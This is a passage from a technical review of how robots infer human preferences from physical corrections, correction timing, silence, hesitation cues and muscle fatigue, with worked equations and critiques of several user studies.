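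The one-at-a-time robot saved effort in simulation but not with real people. Participants rated it as better at picking out what they wanted to change and less likely to learn things they would have to undo, but they did not feel more successful at teaching it. The main gain was that the robot learned a more accurate objective when two weights were wrong. This might save effort on later cups, but the study did not test it.

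### Pushes that make sense only together

Both rules treat each push as separate evidence. This can fail when a person cannot fix everything at once. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, give the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm away from the wet patch brings it closer to the second and squeezes the bag, so the person moves the second arm to restore the bag's shape. A robot that interprets the first push without considering the second will infer that the person doesn't mind crushed groceries.

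Waiting until the end and looking only at the final path is not a full solution either. The robot can't improve during the task, and the final path may still hold the bag badly in places that the person had no chance to fix. Li and colleagues instead score the whole series of $n$ pushes:

$$D(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho^{\,n-i} R(\xi_h^i;\theta) - \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert u_h^i \rVert^2$$

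Here $\xi_h^i$ is the path after the $i$th push, $R$ is its total reward under the weights $\theta$, and $\rho$ reduces the influence of earlier paths. The last term subtracts a penalty for the person's effort. The robot compares this score with $D^*(\theta)$, the best score anyone with those weights could have achieved with the same number of pushes. The probability of the series is roughly $e^{D(\theta) - D^*(\theta)}$.

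The comparison makes the second push informative because someone who didn't care about the bag's shape would have had little reason to put effort into restoring it. Weights that ignore the shape therefore fit the pair of pushes poorly. Finding $D^*$ is slow because the computer has to search over both the timing and the direction of every push, so the researchers calculate it before the task for a limited set of candidate weights.

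Nine people tested the method on two real robot arms, with five series of corrections each. The robot had to identify the right objective from three candidates. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the pushes as a series, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is the usual assumption. Guessing would have succeeded about 33% of the time, so the robot did no better than guessing when it assumed independence.

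The advantage depends on the task. In an online test with 15 people and simulated robots, the final path was about as informative as the whole series when people steered one robot, but much less informative when they steered two. Both tests also gave people an objective to teach, and choosing among three candidates is far easier than estimating weights that could take any value.

### How sure the robot is of each weight

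A robot can also protect what it has already learned by recording how sure it is of each weight. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, do this with a *Kalman filter*, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It replaces the fixed learning rate with a gain $G$ that the robot recalculates after each correction. For a single weight that affects only its own feature, the gain and the new variance are

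$$G = \frac{H(P+M)}{H^2(P+M)+N}, \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-GH)(P+M)$$

$P$ is the variance of the robot's estimate, so a large $P$ means the robot is unsure. $M$ allows for small changes in what the person wants, and $N$ is the amount of noise in their corrections. $H$ measures how much the feature's total would change if the weight changed.

Suppose $H$ and $N$ are 1 and $M$ is 0. If the robot knows little about the height weight, with a variance of 1, its gain is 0.5. The correction reduces the variance to 0.5, so the gain for the next one is about 0.33. If the robot is already confident about the tilt weight, with a variance of 0.01, the gain for tilt is about 0.01. With these starting variances, a push that changes both features equally moves the height weight about 50 times as far as the tilt weight. This reduces unintended learning without making the robot choose one feature, but it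 would also make a wrong weight hard to correct if the robot is confident in it.

In an example from Losey and O'Malley, a person pushes a robot arm carrying coffee away from a laptop, which also moves it away from a nearby table. If the robot keeps a variance for each weight, it can be confident about the laptop but unsure about the table.

The robot can use this uncertainty in two ways. While the person is still teaching it, it can start its next run close to the table, where a correction would be most informative. This only works if the path passes near the relevant object. When the laptop is too far away, no small correction changes the laptop feature, so $H$ is close to zero and the robot learns nothing about it. Once the person has stopped giving corrections, the robot can plan cautiously. It considers weights one standard deviation above and below its estimates and plans for the least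 favourable set. In the example, it would keep away from the table until it was more certain.

Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only on simulated people, in 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and the starting point. Each simulated person corrected only the worst waypoint on the path, and moved it only part of the way to where they wanted it, which violated the filter's assumption about noise. The filter still learned faster than a method with a fixed learning rate. Letting the robot choose the arrangement helped most when it already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

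### When no weights explain the push

A variance shows how unsure the robot is about its weights, but not whether it has the right features. A person may push a cup away from their body because they fear spilling it on their clothes. If the robot has features only for height and distance from a laptop, no combination of weights will be right. The robot may still become very sure of a wrong combination, because each push makes some weights look better than others.

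Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, look for human input that is improbable under every set of weights. Instead of fixing $\beta$, the reliability constant in the noisy-rational model, they treat it as a second unknown and update the probability $b$ of each combination of $\theta$ and $\beta$:

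$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(u_h \mid \theta,\beta)\; b(\theta,\beta)$$

If some set of weights explains the input well, the probability concentrates on those weights and a high $\beta$. If no set does, the best remaining explanation is that the person acted almost at random, so the probability shifts to low values of $\beta$ and spreads across the weights. The researchers call $\beta$ the robot's *situational confidence*. They also fix the overall size of the weights, because doubling every weight and halving $\beta$ would give the same probabilities.

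Suppose a robot has just two hypotheses: that the person wants the cup low, or that they want it away from the laptop. The person can do one of four things, with these values under each hypothesis:

| Action | Wants the cup low | Wants it away from the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Press down | 2 | 0 |
| Push away from the laptop | 0 | 2 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Push away from their own body | 0 | 0.5 |

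The person pushes the cup away from their body. Neither hypothesis explains this, since doing nothing would have been better under both. The push gets a value of 0.5 under the laptop hypothesis only because it happens to take the cup slightly further from the laptop.

If the robot assumes that people are fairly reliable, with $\beta$ fixed at 2, one such push raises the probability of the laptop hypothesis from 50% to 73%. A second raises it to 88%. Suppose the robot also considers a $\beta$ of 0.1, at which people act almost at random, and starts with even odds between the two values. After two pushes, the probability of the laptop hypothesis is only 53%, while the probability of the low $\beta$ is 98%. The robot has rightly learned almost nothing about the laptop, and the high probability of the low $\beta$ is a sign that something is missing.

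### A faster test for use during a push

Bobu and colleagues use this joint calculation for complete demonstrations, which the computer can analyse afterwards. It is too slow for a push in the middle of a task, so for corrections they estimate $\beta$ first and the weights second. They start from the change in features that a push produced and find the smallest push $u_h^*$ that would have produced the same change. The estimate is

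$$\hat\beta = \frac{m}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u_h \rVert^2 - \lVert u_h^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

where $m$ is the number of dimensions in which the person can push. The idea is that people don't waste effort. Suppose the robot has only a height feature, and a person pushes down with 5 newtons and sideways with 1. A push of 5 newtons straight down would have had the same effect on height, so the difference in the brackets is 26 − 25 = 1. If they push down with 5 newtons and sideways with 12, the difference is 169 − 25 = 144, and $\hat\beta$ is 144 times smaller. Most of the second push did nothing that the robot can measure, so it was probably about something else.

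The robot converts $\hat\beta$ into a probability $p$ that its features explain the push, and multiplies the usual update by it:

$$\hat\theta^{t+1} = \hat\theta^t + \alpha\, p \left( \Phi(\xi_h^t) - \Phi(\xi_r^t) \right)$$

This is the ordinary update rule when $p$ is 1, and it leaves the weights unchanged when $p$ is 0. To find typical values of $\hat\beta$, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people told to correct a particular feature. They calculated $\hat\beta$ with and without that feature in the robot's list, and it was reliably higher with the feature. The method needs this calibration, which the researchers could not yet automate.

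For the main user study, Bobu and colleagues recruited another 12 people, ten of them with technical backgrounds. The participants corrected the height of a cup in two tasks and its angle in two others. For each kind of correction, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Everyone tried both a fixed and an estimated $\beta$, without knowing how either method worked.

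| Estimated compared with fixed β | Robot had the feature | Robot lacked the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in features from the desired path | No reliable difference (p = 0.9991) | Smaller (p = 0.001) |
| Total movement of the weights during learning | No reliable difference (p = 0.1584) | Less (p = 0.0025) |

The estimate therefore helped when the robot lacked the feature and did no detectable harm when the robot had it. In the survey, participants also reported less unintended learning with the estimated $\beta$ (p = 0.0046). Their ratings did not differ reliably on whether the robot completed the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood how they wanted it done (p = 0.46). This is expected, because a robot that disregards a push it can't explain still hasn't learned what the person wanted.

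### A missing feature that looks like noise

Bobu and colleagues identify a more basic limit, which is that the robot detects a missing feature only if its existing features explain the person's behaviour badly. With a large and flexible set of hypotheses, some set of weights will usually explain any single push fairly well, and the robot can treat whatever is left unexplained as human noise. In the example above, a robot with an extra feature for distance from a window behind the laptop might have found an explanation that fit the push perfectly but was wrong. Giving the robot more features makes it less likely to lack the right one, but also makes a missing feature harder to detect. The researchers propose collecting more input from more varied situations, since a wrong explanation is unlikely to fit all of them.

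The study's own recordings include a case of this. Twelve people were asked to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their bodies, although the robot had no feature for that. From one starting position, the robot correctly ended up with low confidence in every hypothesis. From another, some people's paths also stayed far from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they were protecting it.

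$\beta$ can also be low when the robot has the right feature. The robot's table feature added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup to just above the table immediately and kept it there. Most people lowered it gradually, so their demonstrations looked noisy, and the robot needed all 12 to identify the objective clearly. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave. The same problem arises when pushes come from accident or weakness rather than preference.

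### Teaching the robot what it lacks

Once the robot suspects that a feature is missing, it could ignore the push, stop and ask for help, or try to learn the feature. With FERL, the robot tries to learn the feature. When a correction does not fit the features it has, it asks the person for several *feature traces*, which *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) defines as series of states in which the value of the new feature never rises.

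The person doesn't have to put a number on any state, because the order is enough. As Ngui and colleagues explain, the software trains a neural network with the *Bradley–Terry model*, a standard formula for the outcome of comparisons. It gives the probability that state $s_i$ has more of the feature than state $s_j$ as

$$\frac{e^{\phi(s_i)}}{e^{\phi(s_i)} + e^{\phi(s_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the network's output $\phi$ so that earlier states in a trace score higher than later ones. It also treats the starting points of different traces as equally strong and their end points as equally weak. A trace with 20 states contains 190 ordered pairs, so a few movements of the arm provide a lot of training data. Once the robot has learned the feature, it can return to the original correction and work out how much weight to give the feature.

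The method assumes that the person knows which aspect of the task they meant to correct, which is reasonable just after they push the arm. The person also needs a way to show the robot ordered states. People can guide a small arm by hand, but remote control or a simulation may be better for a large machine. In a user study in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), participants taught the robot good features and found the procedure intuitive. Learning the features before the weights also reduced the data the robot needed to learn an objective. However, when the robot learns from demonstrations rather than corrections, nothing prompts it to ask for a feature, and the person has to teach each one in turn.

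Adding features can also do harm. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which edits a robot's features after corrections in words and demonstrations. The researchers collected corrections from people who watched a simulated Franka arm, and combined them with expert demonstrations on the real one. FLEX learned the objective by the end of the series and then maintained its performance. All the comparison methods got worse as they accumulated spurious features. Some moved the arm so erratically that the researchers kept participants away from the real robot. A robot that adds a feature after every puzzling push therefore needs a way to revise or remove bad ones.

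### Robots that say what they are unsure about

Sometimes the robot has the right feature but people have given it too little information about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, address this problem for demonstrations rather than pushes. A person who concentrates on keeping a cup upright may pass a laptop at a different distance each time. They may not care about the laptop, or they may care but have been too busy with the cup. To represent this, the researchers give each feature its own $\beta_i$, so that the probability of a path $\xi$ is proportional to

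$$\exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \Phi_i(\xi)\right)$$

Attention $\beta_i$ and preference $\theta_i$ appear only as a product. If the product is close to zero, the robot can't tell from the demonstrations which of the two is making it small, so it has to ask.

Its method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations that either pursue or ignore the feature. A large language model removes features that are unlikely to matter for the task, so the robot doesn't ask about a fork on the table. The robot then names the doubtful feature, for example by saying it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives the named feature a high $\beta_i$ and the others a low one. For the original demonstrations,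 it does the reverse.

Merker and colleagues tested this in simulation on a seven-joint arm carrying coffee, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones. When the initial demonstrations neglected one of four relevant features, ASQ recovered the objective better than asking about randomly chosen features. The advantage was less consistent when the demonstrations neglected two.

The researchers then tested the questions with 12 people and a real Franka arm. In one condition the robot only asked for more demonstrations, in another it first showed the path it would currently take, and in the third it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the quality of the robot's chosen paths, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst and best test paths. Quality rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but fell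 by 0.016 when it showed its path and by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations.

The improvement is small and depends on how the robot weights the demonstrations. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation lowered quality by 0.017. When they applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer reliable. The question seems to help largely because it lets the robot know what the person was paying attention to, which justifies the weighting. Most people who were asked it reported concentrating on the named feature, whereas those who had watched the robot's path often misjudged what was wrong with it.

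In this study, the explanation always named the right feature, so the study does not show how people would respond if the robot asked about the wrong one. The researchers had also told participants about all four goals beforehand. With ASQ, the robot can ask only about features it already has, so ASQ complements FERL rather than replacing it.

Naming the feature did not reduce people's workload or the time they needed for each demonstration. Five of the 12 people preferred the explanation, five preferred to watch the robot's path first, and two preferred no guidance. One person who preferred to watch first found it easier to make the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", which is close to what people do when they push a moving arm.

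## What do the timing of a correction, a hesitation and silence reveal?

Before pushing a robot's arm, a person watches it, leaves it alone for a while, and then decides that it needs correcting. If they let the robot carry a cup high above the table for three seconds and step in only as the cup nears a laptop, the laptop is a more likely reason for the push than the height. The update rule of Losey and colleagues does not account for how long the person waited.

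Suppose a robot is carrying a block towards a red hole when a person takes hold of its gripper. The first movement of their hand favours a blue hole over the red one by 60% to 40%. People who want the block in the red hole would seldom interrupt a robot already heading there. Say they have a 1% chance of stepping in at this moment, compared with 4% for people who want the blue hole. Multiplying the two pieces of evidence gives 0.60 × 0.04 = 0.024 for blue and 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 for red. The blue hole is now about 86% likely to be the one the person wants, although they have hardly moved the block.

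A person touches the robot slightly after deciding to correct it. If the arm moves at 20 centimetres per second and the person needs 0.7 seconds to notice a problem, decide and reach out, the arm travels 14 centimetres past the point they objected to.

### What prompts people to step in

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, by researchers at Yale University, uses data from 120 people who supervised a seven-joint arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. The robot handled 64 blocks in each session, and the researchers sometimes gave it a target that was slightly off or the wrong colour. The robot followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus, although the researchers told participants that it was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn them a bonus. The data include 3,585 corrections, and the analysis uses only the first in each trial.

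The researchers described the robot's motion at each moment with seven features.

| Feature | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Expected velocity | How closely the arm's velocity matches that of a smooth, natural-looking path to the goal |
| Expected position | How far the arm is from where that smooth path would put it |
| Directness | How closely the arm's direction matches a straight line to the goal |
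| Consistency | How closely the arm's direction matches its direction a moment earlier |
| Legibility | How clearly the motion so far points to this goal rather than another |
| Progress | Distance left to the goal |
| Efficiency | Whether the total length of the path is getting longer than it needs to be |

They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to estimate the probability that the person has intervened by each moment. As a baseline, they trained the same network on efficiency alone. This follows the usual noisy-rational assumption that people become more likely to intervene as the robot's behaviour gets worse.

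The network with seven features was better at predicting whether a correction would happen, especially when the researchers included late corrections. It was also better at predicting when the correction would happen, except in the set limited to the first 70% of the path. No single feature accounted for the advantage. Removing efficiency made predictions worse in most tests, and removing directness did so for corrections in the middle of the range. Removing the distance to the goal improved predictions, so people seem to respond more to how the arm is moving than to how far it still has to go.

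The researchers conclude that people judge the whole motion up to that point as well as the arm's current state. Their comparison doesn't establish this, because both networks could use the history of the motion. It does show that path length is too narrow a measure of what people object to. A noisy-rational model with a richer objective might have closed part of the gap.

### Guessing the goal at first contact

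The researchers then used the timing to work out where the person wanted the block. They divided an area of 40 by 60 centimetres into a grid of possible goals, one centimetre apart, and scored each goal $g$ by

$$P(g) \propto P(t_c \mid g, \xi)^{\alpha}\; P(c \mid g)^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $t_c$ is when the person intervened, $\xi$ is the robot's planned path, and $c$ is the spatial evidence from the person's hand. At the start of a correction, that evidence is where they grasped the gripper and the velocity they gave it. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the timing counts, and the researchers chose 0.8 after trying several values.

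Multiplying the two terms is valid only if timing and spatial evidence are independent once the goal is known. The correlations between timing and horizontal grasp position were below 0.1, but the correlation with grasp height was −0.60 because the gripper comes down as it nears the board. The researchers accept this dependence because the goals differ only in the horizontal plane.

Combining timing with spatial evidence located the goal more accurately than either alone when the researchers used only corrections from the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the path. A robot could use this to start helping before the person has finished moving it. When the researchers included corrections from the last tenth of the path, the combination did worse than spatial evidence alone. By then the gripper is usually close to the right hole, so the place where people take hold of it is nearly enough to identify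 the goal.

In a later analysis of the same data, Wang kept only the corrections from the first 90% of the path, which left 876. If the two analyses otherwise selected the data in the same way, about three quarters of all corrections came in the last tenth of the path, where timing did not help.

Timing also added nothing once the robot knew where the person had let go of the gripper. People usually released it very near the goal, so there was little left to infer. The choice of $\alpha$ may also have contributed, because the researchers picked 0.8 for evidence from the start of a correction, which heavily discounts a release point that is almost conclusive. A fairer test would be a task in which the end of a correction leaves more doubt, such as carrying a cup past several objects.

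### Comparisons before and after a correction

The goal in that study is a location. To learn what people value along the way, Wang turns each correction into many small comparisons. In each pair, one state of the robot is better than another, and a neural network learns a value $V$ for every state that agrees with as many pairs as possible. The probability that a person prefers state $a$ to state $b$ is

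$$P(a \succ b) = \Theta\!\left(\frac{V(a) - V(b)}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$, set to 0.1, is the amount of noise in people's preferences. Two states of equal value give 50%, and a difference of 0.1 gives 84%.

In the pairs from after the intervention, the person replaced the rest of the robot's plan with their own motion, so their motion is better than the plan. The software can compare the two as wholes, or divide each into 30 points and compare them point by point.

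Comparing pairs of moments from before an intervention requires an assumption about what leads people to intervene. One assumption is that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse until the person steps in, so each moment is worse than the one before it. Another is that the behaviour seems to improve, reaches a peak and then gets worse. The person never reports when the peak was, so the software alternates between estimating when it occurred and retraining the network. Under either assumption, the software can compare only neighbouring moments or every possible pair. Five seconds of motion at ten readings per second gives 49 neighbouring pairs, or 1,225 pairs in all.

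Nobody can observe the person's true values, so the study tests the learned values indirectly in two ways. The first test measures how well they identify the goal the person had in mind, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the inferred probabilities match the target exactly. The second measures how well they predict the time until the person steps in. The results are averages for the neural networks, using neighbouring pairs where the data come from before the intervention.

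| Assumption behind the pairs | Error in the goal | Error in the time of intervention |
|---|---|---|
| The corrected path as a whole beats the plan | 0.703 | 1.12 seconds |
| Each point of the corrected path beats its counterpart in the plan | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Value rises to a peak, then falls until the intervention | 0.239 | 1.11 seconds |
| Value falls steadily until the intervention | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |

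People's actions after stepping in thus predicted their goal better, while what they had watched beforehand better predicted when they would step in. Combining the best method of each kind worked well on both tests, but did not reliably beat the best single method on either. Comparing all the moments before an intervention worked less well than comparing only neighbouring moments. An intervention seems to be better evidence of a gradual decline than of the exact ranking of all the earlier moments.

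The form of the value function mattered even more. When Wang replaced the neural network with a weighted sum of features, the form that Losey and colleagues use for objectives, the lowest error in the goal rose from 0.073 to 1.574. This may be partly because the features describe how the arm moves relative to a goal, and higher values of them are not consistently better or worse.

The learned values also carried over to people whose corrections the network had never seen, with little loss of accuracy. When Wang shuffled the order of the values, predictions of when the person would intervene got worse for five of the six methods tested, so the order contained useful information.

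The errors of about one second are less impressive than they look. Wang trained and tested separate models on corrections from three parts of the path, two of which each covered only a tenth of it. The robot's paths lasted roughly 16 seconds, so the timing of a correction in either of those two parts could vary by only about 1.6 seconds. Wang did not compare the models with a baseline that uses only the typical timing of corrections, so it is unclear how much of their accuracy comes from knowing roughly when people tend to act. All the test data also ended in a correction, so the models predicted when a person would step in, but not whether they would. No robot has yet used the learned values to choose its motions.

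### When nobody corrects the robot

People don't correct most of what a robot does, so silence could be a large source of data. Under the update rule of Losey and colleagues, silence leaves the weights unchanged, because the intended trajectory is the same as the planned one when the person applies no force. Other methods treat silence as approval. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Spencer and colleagues use the moment of intervention to divide a robot's actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

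The noisy-rational model gives silence a value between these extremes. In the earlier example with three options, a person who likes cups low does nothing 24% of the time, and a person who doesn't care about height does nothing 58% of the time. If the robot starts with even odds and the person does nothing about one high cup, the probability that they don't care about height rises to 70%. After five in a row, it reaches 99%.

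This calculation assumes that the person was watching. If they look up for only one cup in five and never intervene when they aren't looking, one undisturbed cup raises the probability to just 52%, and five raise it to 59%. A robot that overestimates how often people are watching will become confident about preferences they never expressed. People may also stay silent because they can't reach the arm, think a small improvement isn't worth the effort, or expect the robot to correct itself.

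The Yale group studied this last possibility in an experiment published in 2025, in which 60 people did the same block task. The researchers programmed the robot to succeed in 75% of the trials for half of the people and in only 25% for the other half. They also varied how the robot moved. Some paths were direct, some made the target obvious early, and some disguised it.

People stepped in sooner when the robot was competent, if its path was direct or its target obvious. With direct paths, they first corrected the competent robot after 13.5 seconds on average and the incompetent one after 14.3 seconds. With obvious targets, the averages were 13.6 and 14.8 seconds. At that point, the competent robot had about 15% of its path left, and the incompetent one less than 5%. The researchers had expected people to trust the competent robot and wait longer. They suggest that people hold a competent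 robot to a higher standard and give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt.

A robot should therefore consider its past performance when interpreting an early correction. Someone used to seeing it perform well may push it after a small deviation, while someone used to its failures may not react to the same deviation. A model that assumes timing depends only on the current motion would infer that these two people have different goals.

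The experiment also tested the assumption that people are willing to exert more effort to make a correction more precise. Effort and precision tended to rise together, but their correlation did not exceed 0.18 in any of the six combinations of competence and motion style. A hard push is therefore weak evidence that the person placed the arm exactly where they wanted it.

### How often silence hides a failure

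In the 2025 experiment, the researchers also counted people's mistakes. According to the published figures, people made unnecessary corrections in 9.8% of the trials in which the competent robot would have succeeded and 2.0% of those in which the incompetent robot would have succeeded. They failed to correct 2.8% of the competent robot's failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's. The researchers conclude that people withhold necessary corrections from an incompetent robot.

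These last two figures do not fit the rest of the results. In 100 trials with the incompetent robot, 75 should fail. If people missed 11.3% of those failures, they left about 8.5 uncorrected. They also left 98% of the 25 successes uncorrected, or 24.5. About 26% of the 33 uncorrected trials would then be failures, but the published figure for this share, which the researchers call the false omission rate, is 4.1%.

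The figures fit much better if someone swapped the two labels. If people missed 4.1% of the failures, they left about 3.1 failures uncorrected, and failures would make up 11.2% of the uncorrected trials, very close to the published 11.3%. Swapping the labels also makes the competent robot's figures fit.

| | Incompetent robot | Competent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |
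| Uncorrected trials that were failures, as published | 4.1% | 7.1% |
| Second row as calculated from the first | 25.7% | 1.0% |
| Second row as calculated after exchanging the labels | 11.2% | 2.6% |

The number of corrections also fits the exchanged rates better than the published ones. People corrected the incompetent robot in 1,411 of its 1,920 trials. The exchanged rates imply about 1,390 corrections, and the published rates about 1,290.

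If the labels are swapped, the conclusion reverses, because people would have missed 7.1% of the competent robot's failures and only 4.1% of the incompetent robot's. That difference may be short-lived. When the researchers left out each person's first eight trials, the two rates were 4.0% and 3.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* summarises the experiment's findings about early and unnecessary corrections but does not mention withheld ones. Until the researchers confirm the labels, it is unclear which robot's failures people are more likely to leave uncorrected.

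The figures for unnecessary corrections may have the same problem. If people interrupted 9.8% of the competent robot's successes, about 24% of its 539 corrections would be unnecessary, compared with less than 1% for the incompetent robot. Yet the researchers apparently found no reliable difference between these shares. If 9.8% for the competent robot and 2.0% for the incompetent one are instead the shares of corrections that were unnecessary, people interrupted about 4% of the competent robot's successes and 6% of the incompetent robot's. The competent robot's share would then be higher only because it had more successes to interrupt and fewer failures to correct.

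With the labels exchanged, silence was strong evidence of success in this experiment. It was roughly 23 times as likely after a success as after a failure for the incompetent robot, and 13 times as likely for the competent one. But the chance that an uncorrected trial was a failure also depended on how often the robot failed overall. About one uncorrected trial in nine was a failure for the incompetent robot, which failed three times for every success, compared with about one in 36 for the competent robot. A robot that counted every uncorrected trial as a good example would therefore collect many more bad examples while it was still performing poorly, which is when it most needs to learn.

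These conditions made it easier to read silence as approval. Participants had no job except watching the robot, they expected to earn money for its successes, and success was easy to judge because a block either fell into the hole or didn't. A worker with their own task will miss more of what the robot does, and may also tolerate many motions that they mildly dislike.

### Detecting hesitation

A person who has not touched the robot may still slow down, stop halfway through a reach or look around for guidance. Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Vision-Based Framework Integrating Attention and Action Cues for Interpretable Cognitive Workload*, treat slow hands during shared work as a sign of hesitation. A camera with a depth sensor tracks the person's hand, and the software counts a moment as hesitation if three conditions hold. The person and the robot are in a period of joint work,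 the current operation is unfinished, and the hand is moving below a threshold speed. The hesitation score is

$$\text{OHD} = \frac{T_{\text{hes}}}{T_{\text{collab}}}$$

where $T_{\text{hes}}$ is the total time that meets all three conditions and $T_{\text{collab}}$ is the total time spent working with the robot. If someone's hands are slow for 6 seconds out of 40, the score is 0.15. The first two conditions prevent the software from counting a rest after the job is done.

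Xiong and colleagues tested software that detects hesitation with ten people who assembled a gearbox from parts that a robot arm handed them. In the interaction they show in detail, two periods of hesitation coincided with changes in skin conductance and muscle activity, but similar changes occurred when the software detected no hesitation. The researchers do not report how many hesitations the software detected correctly or how often it detected one that wasn't there, so its accuracy is unknown.

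The paper's broader evidence is for a workload score that combines hesitation with four other indicators, such as how often the person looks from one area to another. This score was related to features of the heartbeat in seven of nine people. The paper doesn't report the direction or strength of the relationship, and one of its p-values is negative, which is impossible. Even a sound result for the combined score would not show that hesitation itself indicates workload.

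Glances may also be a sign of hesitation. In *Towards Automated Hesitation Detection During Support-System Enhanced Industrial Assembly*, Joundi, Durnez and colleagues put 27 people in a virtual factory with a collaborative robot. The robot handed them each piece with full guidance on its position and rotation, with the right position but the wrong rotation, or with no guidance. An eye tracker in the headset counted how often they looked back at a screen with instructions. They looked most often with no guidance and least often with full guidance, and all the differences were statistically significant.

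It is less certain that these glances were hesitation. Without guidance from the robot, even confident people had to look at the screen to find out where a piece went. The number of glances was also only weakly correlated with how difficult people found a step (|r| = 0.22) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in their ratings. People gave those ratings after learning whether they had placed the piece correctly, which may have weakened the relationship.

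Some studies do report accuracy for states related to hesitation, such as trust. In a simulated chemical-mixing job, *A Data Driven Approach Utilizing Body Motion Data for Trust Evaluation* classified a person's level of trust in a robot from their movements with over 90% accuracy. That figure doesn't show how accurately hesitation can be detected, since someone may trust the robot completely and still stop because they have forgotten which part comes next.

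A detector of hesitation also needs correctly labelled examples. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bacula, 2026) provides recordings of dancers reaching for a tower of wooden blocks with slight, significant and extreme hesitancy. Its main purpose is to help robots express hesitancy in a way people understand. The labels are clear because the dancers were acting, but a worker who is unsure what to do may move much less expressively.

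### Why a person might pause

Many states of mind can slow a person's hands, including some that have nothing to do with the robot's behaviour. Xiong and colleagues' definition of hesitation even includes waiting for the robot to help. If the robot is late with a part, the person's hands stop and the hesitation score rises, even though the person knows exactly what they want to do. The software should therefore check the robot's timing before it treats a pause as a sign of doubt.

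*Gaze and movement adaptation in response to delayed robotic movement during turn-taking* compares robot delays of 4 and 10 seconds. The researchers expected people to assume the robot was thinking during the shorter delay and stay engaged, but to lose interest during the longer one. If so, a person's gaze could wander because of a robot delay that began several seconds earlier.

A person who hesitates may also be thinking, which is a normal part of skilled work. Looking at the next part before picking it up can prevent a mistake, and a robot that responds by slowing down or offering help would interrupt that thinking. Distraction can look the same. *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions* examines people whom a robot is helping to dress, and criticises earlier work for assuming that a person either adapts correctly to the robot or keeps behaving consistently. A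 distracted person may stop cooperating with the robot's motion without objecting to it.

Fear is the explanation with the most serious consequences, because a frightened person needs the robot to back off. In *Identifying the impact of robot speed and task time* (2025), 20 people doing an assembly task had higher stress and mental workload beside a fast robot than beside a slow one. But a person's sudden movement is poor evidence of fear. *Acceptance of Industrial Collaborative Robots by People With Disabilities in Sheltered Workshops* reports that five of ten participants flinched as a robot arm moved to its closest position. The researchers did not interpret any participant's behavior as fear or discomfort, and five participants showed signs of joy when they first worked with the arm.

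People also hesitate because they are reluctant. In *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, researchers told participants to strike a robot and measured how long they took to stand up. Most took less than 25 seconds, and three refused. The same delay could have come from feeling sorry for the robot, worrying about breaking it, or wondering whether the instruction was serious. The paper argues that researchers should ask people more open questions.

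Mistaking one cause for another matters most when the robot acts on its interpretation. Xiong and colleagues suggest a slower or smoother handover when a person hesitates more, although they have not tested whether this helps. Manzardo et al. (2026) already adjust a robot's speed and path during assembly, using gaze as a measure of attention and pupil size as a measure of mental workload. If someone is waiting for a part and the robot slows down because it interprets the wait as hesitation, they will wait longer, and the robot may interpret this as further hesitation.

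Context can rule out some explanations for a person's reaction. Kate Candon studies how people react to a robot partner in a video game. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), she describes discarding a reaction because events in the game showed that the player was just confused. She found it hard to learn from unintended reactions alone, so she now combines them with deliberate feedback, which people give by pressing a button for a good or a bad job.

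## How can a robot estimate effort and fatigue?

People also slow down when their muscles tire, but the force they apply may not change. In *Estimating Human Muscular Fatigue in Dynamic Collaborative Robotic Tasks with Learning-Based Models* (Kiki, Niaz and colleagues, 2026), ten people moved a robot's handle from side to side until they could no longer continue. The force they applied did not change significantly from cycle to cycle, so a robot that measured only force would not have detected their fatigue until they stopped.

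Much of the research on fatigue starts with EMG, which measures the electrical activity of muscles, because this activity changes as muscles tire. A robot can estimate effort fairly directly from EMG. Fatigue is harder to estimate because it depends on what the muscle has done since its last proper rest, so the robot has to look for indirect signs of it or add up the effort over time.

### From electrodes to a percentage

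When a muscle contracts, brief voltage pulses travel along its fibres. Electrodes on the skin pick up the combined pulses of many fibres as a voltage that swings rapidly above and below zero. The swings get larger as the muscle works harder, but their size also depends on the person's skin and where the electrodes sit, so raw voltages can't be compared between people, or between days for the same person.

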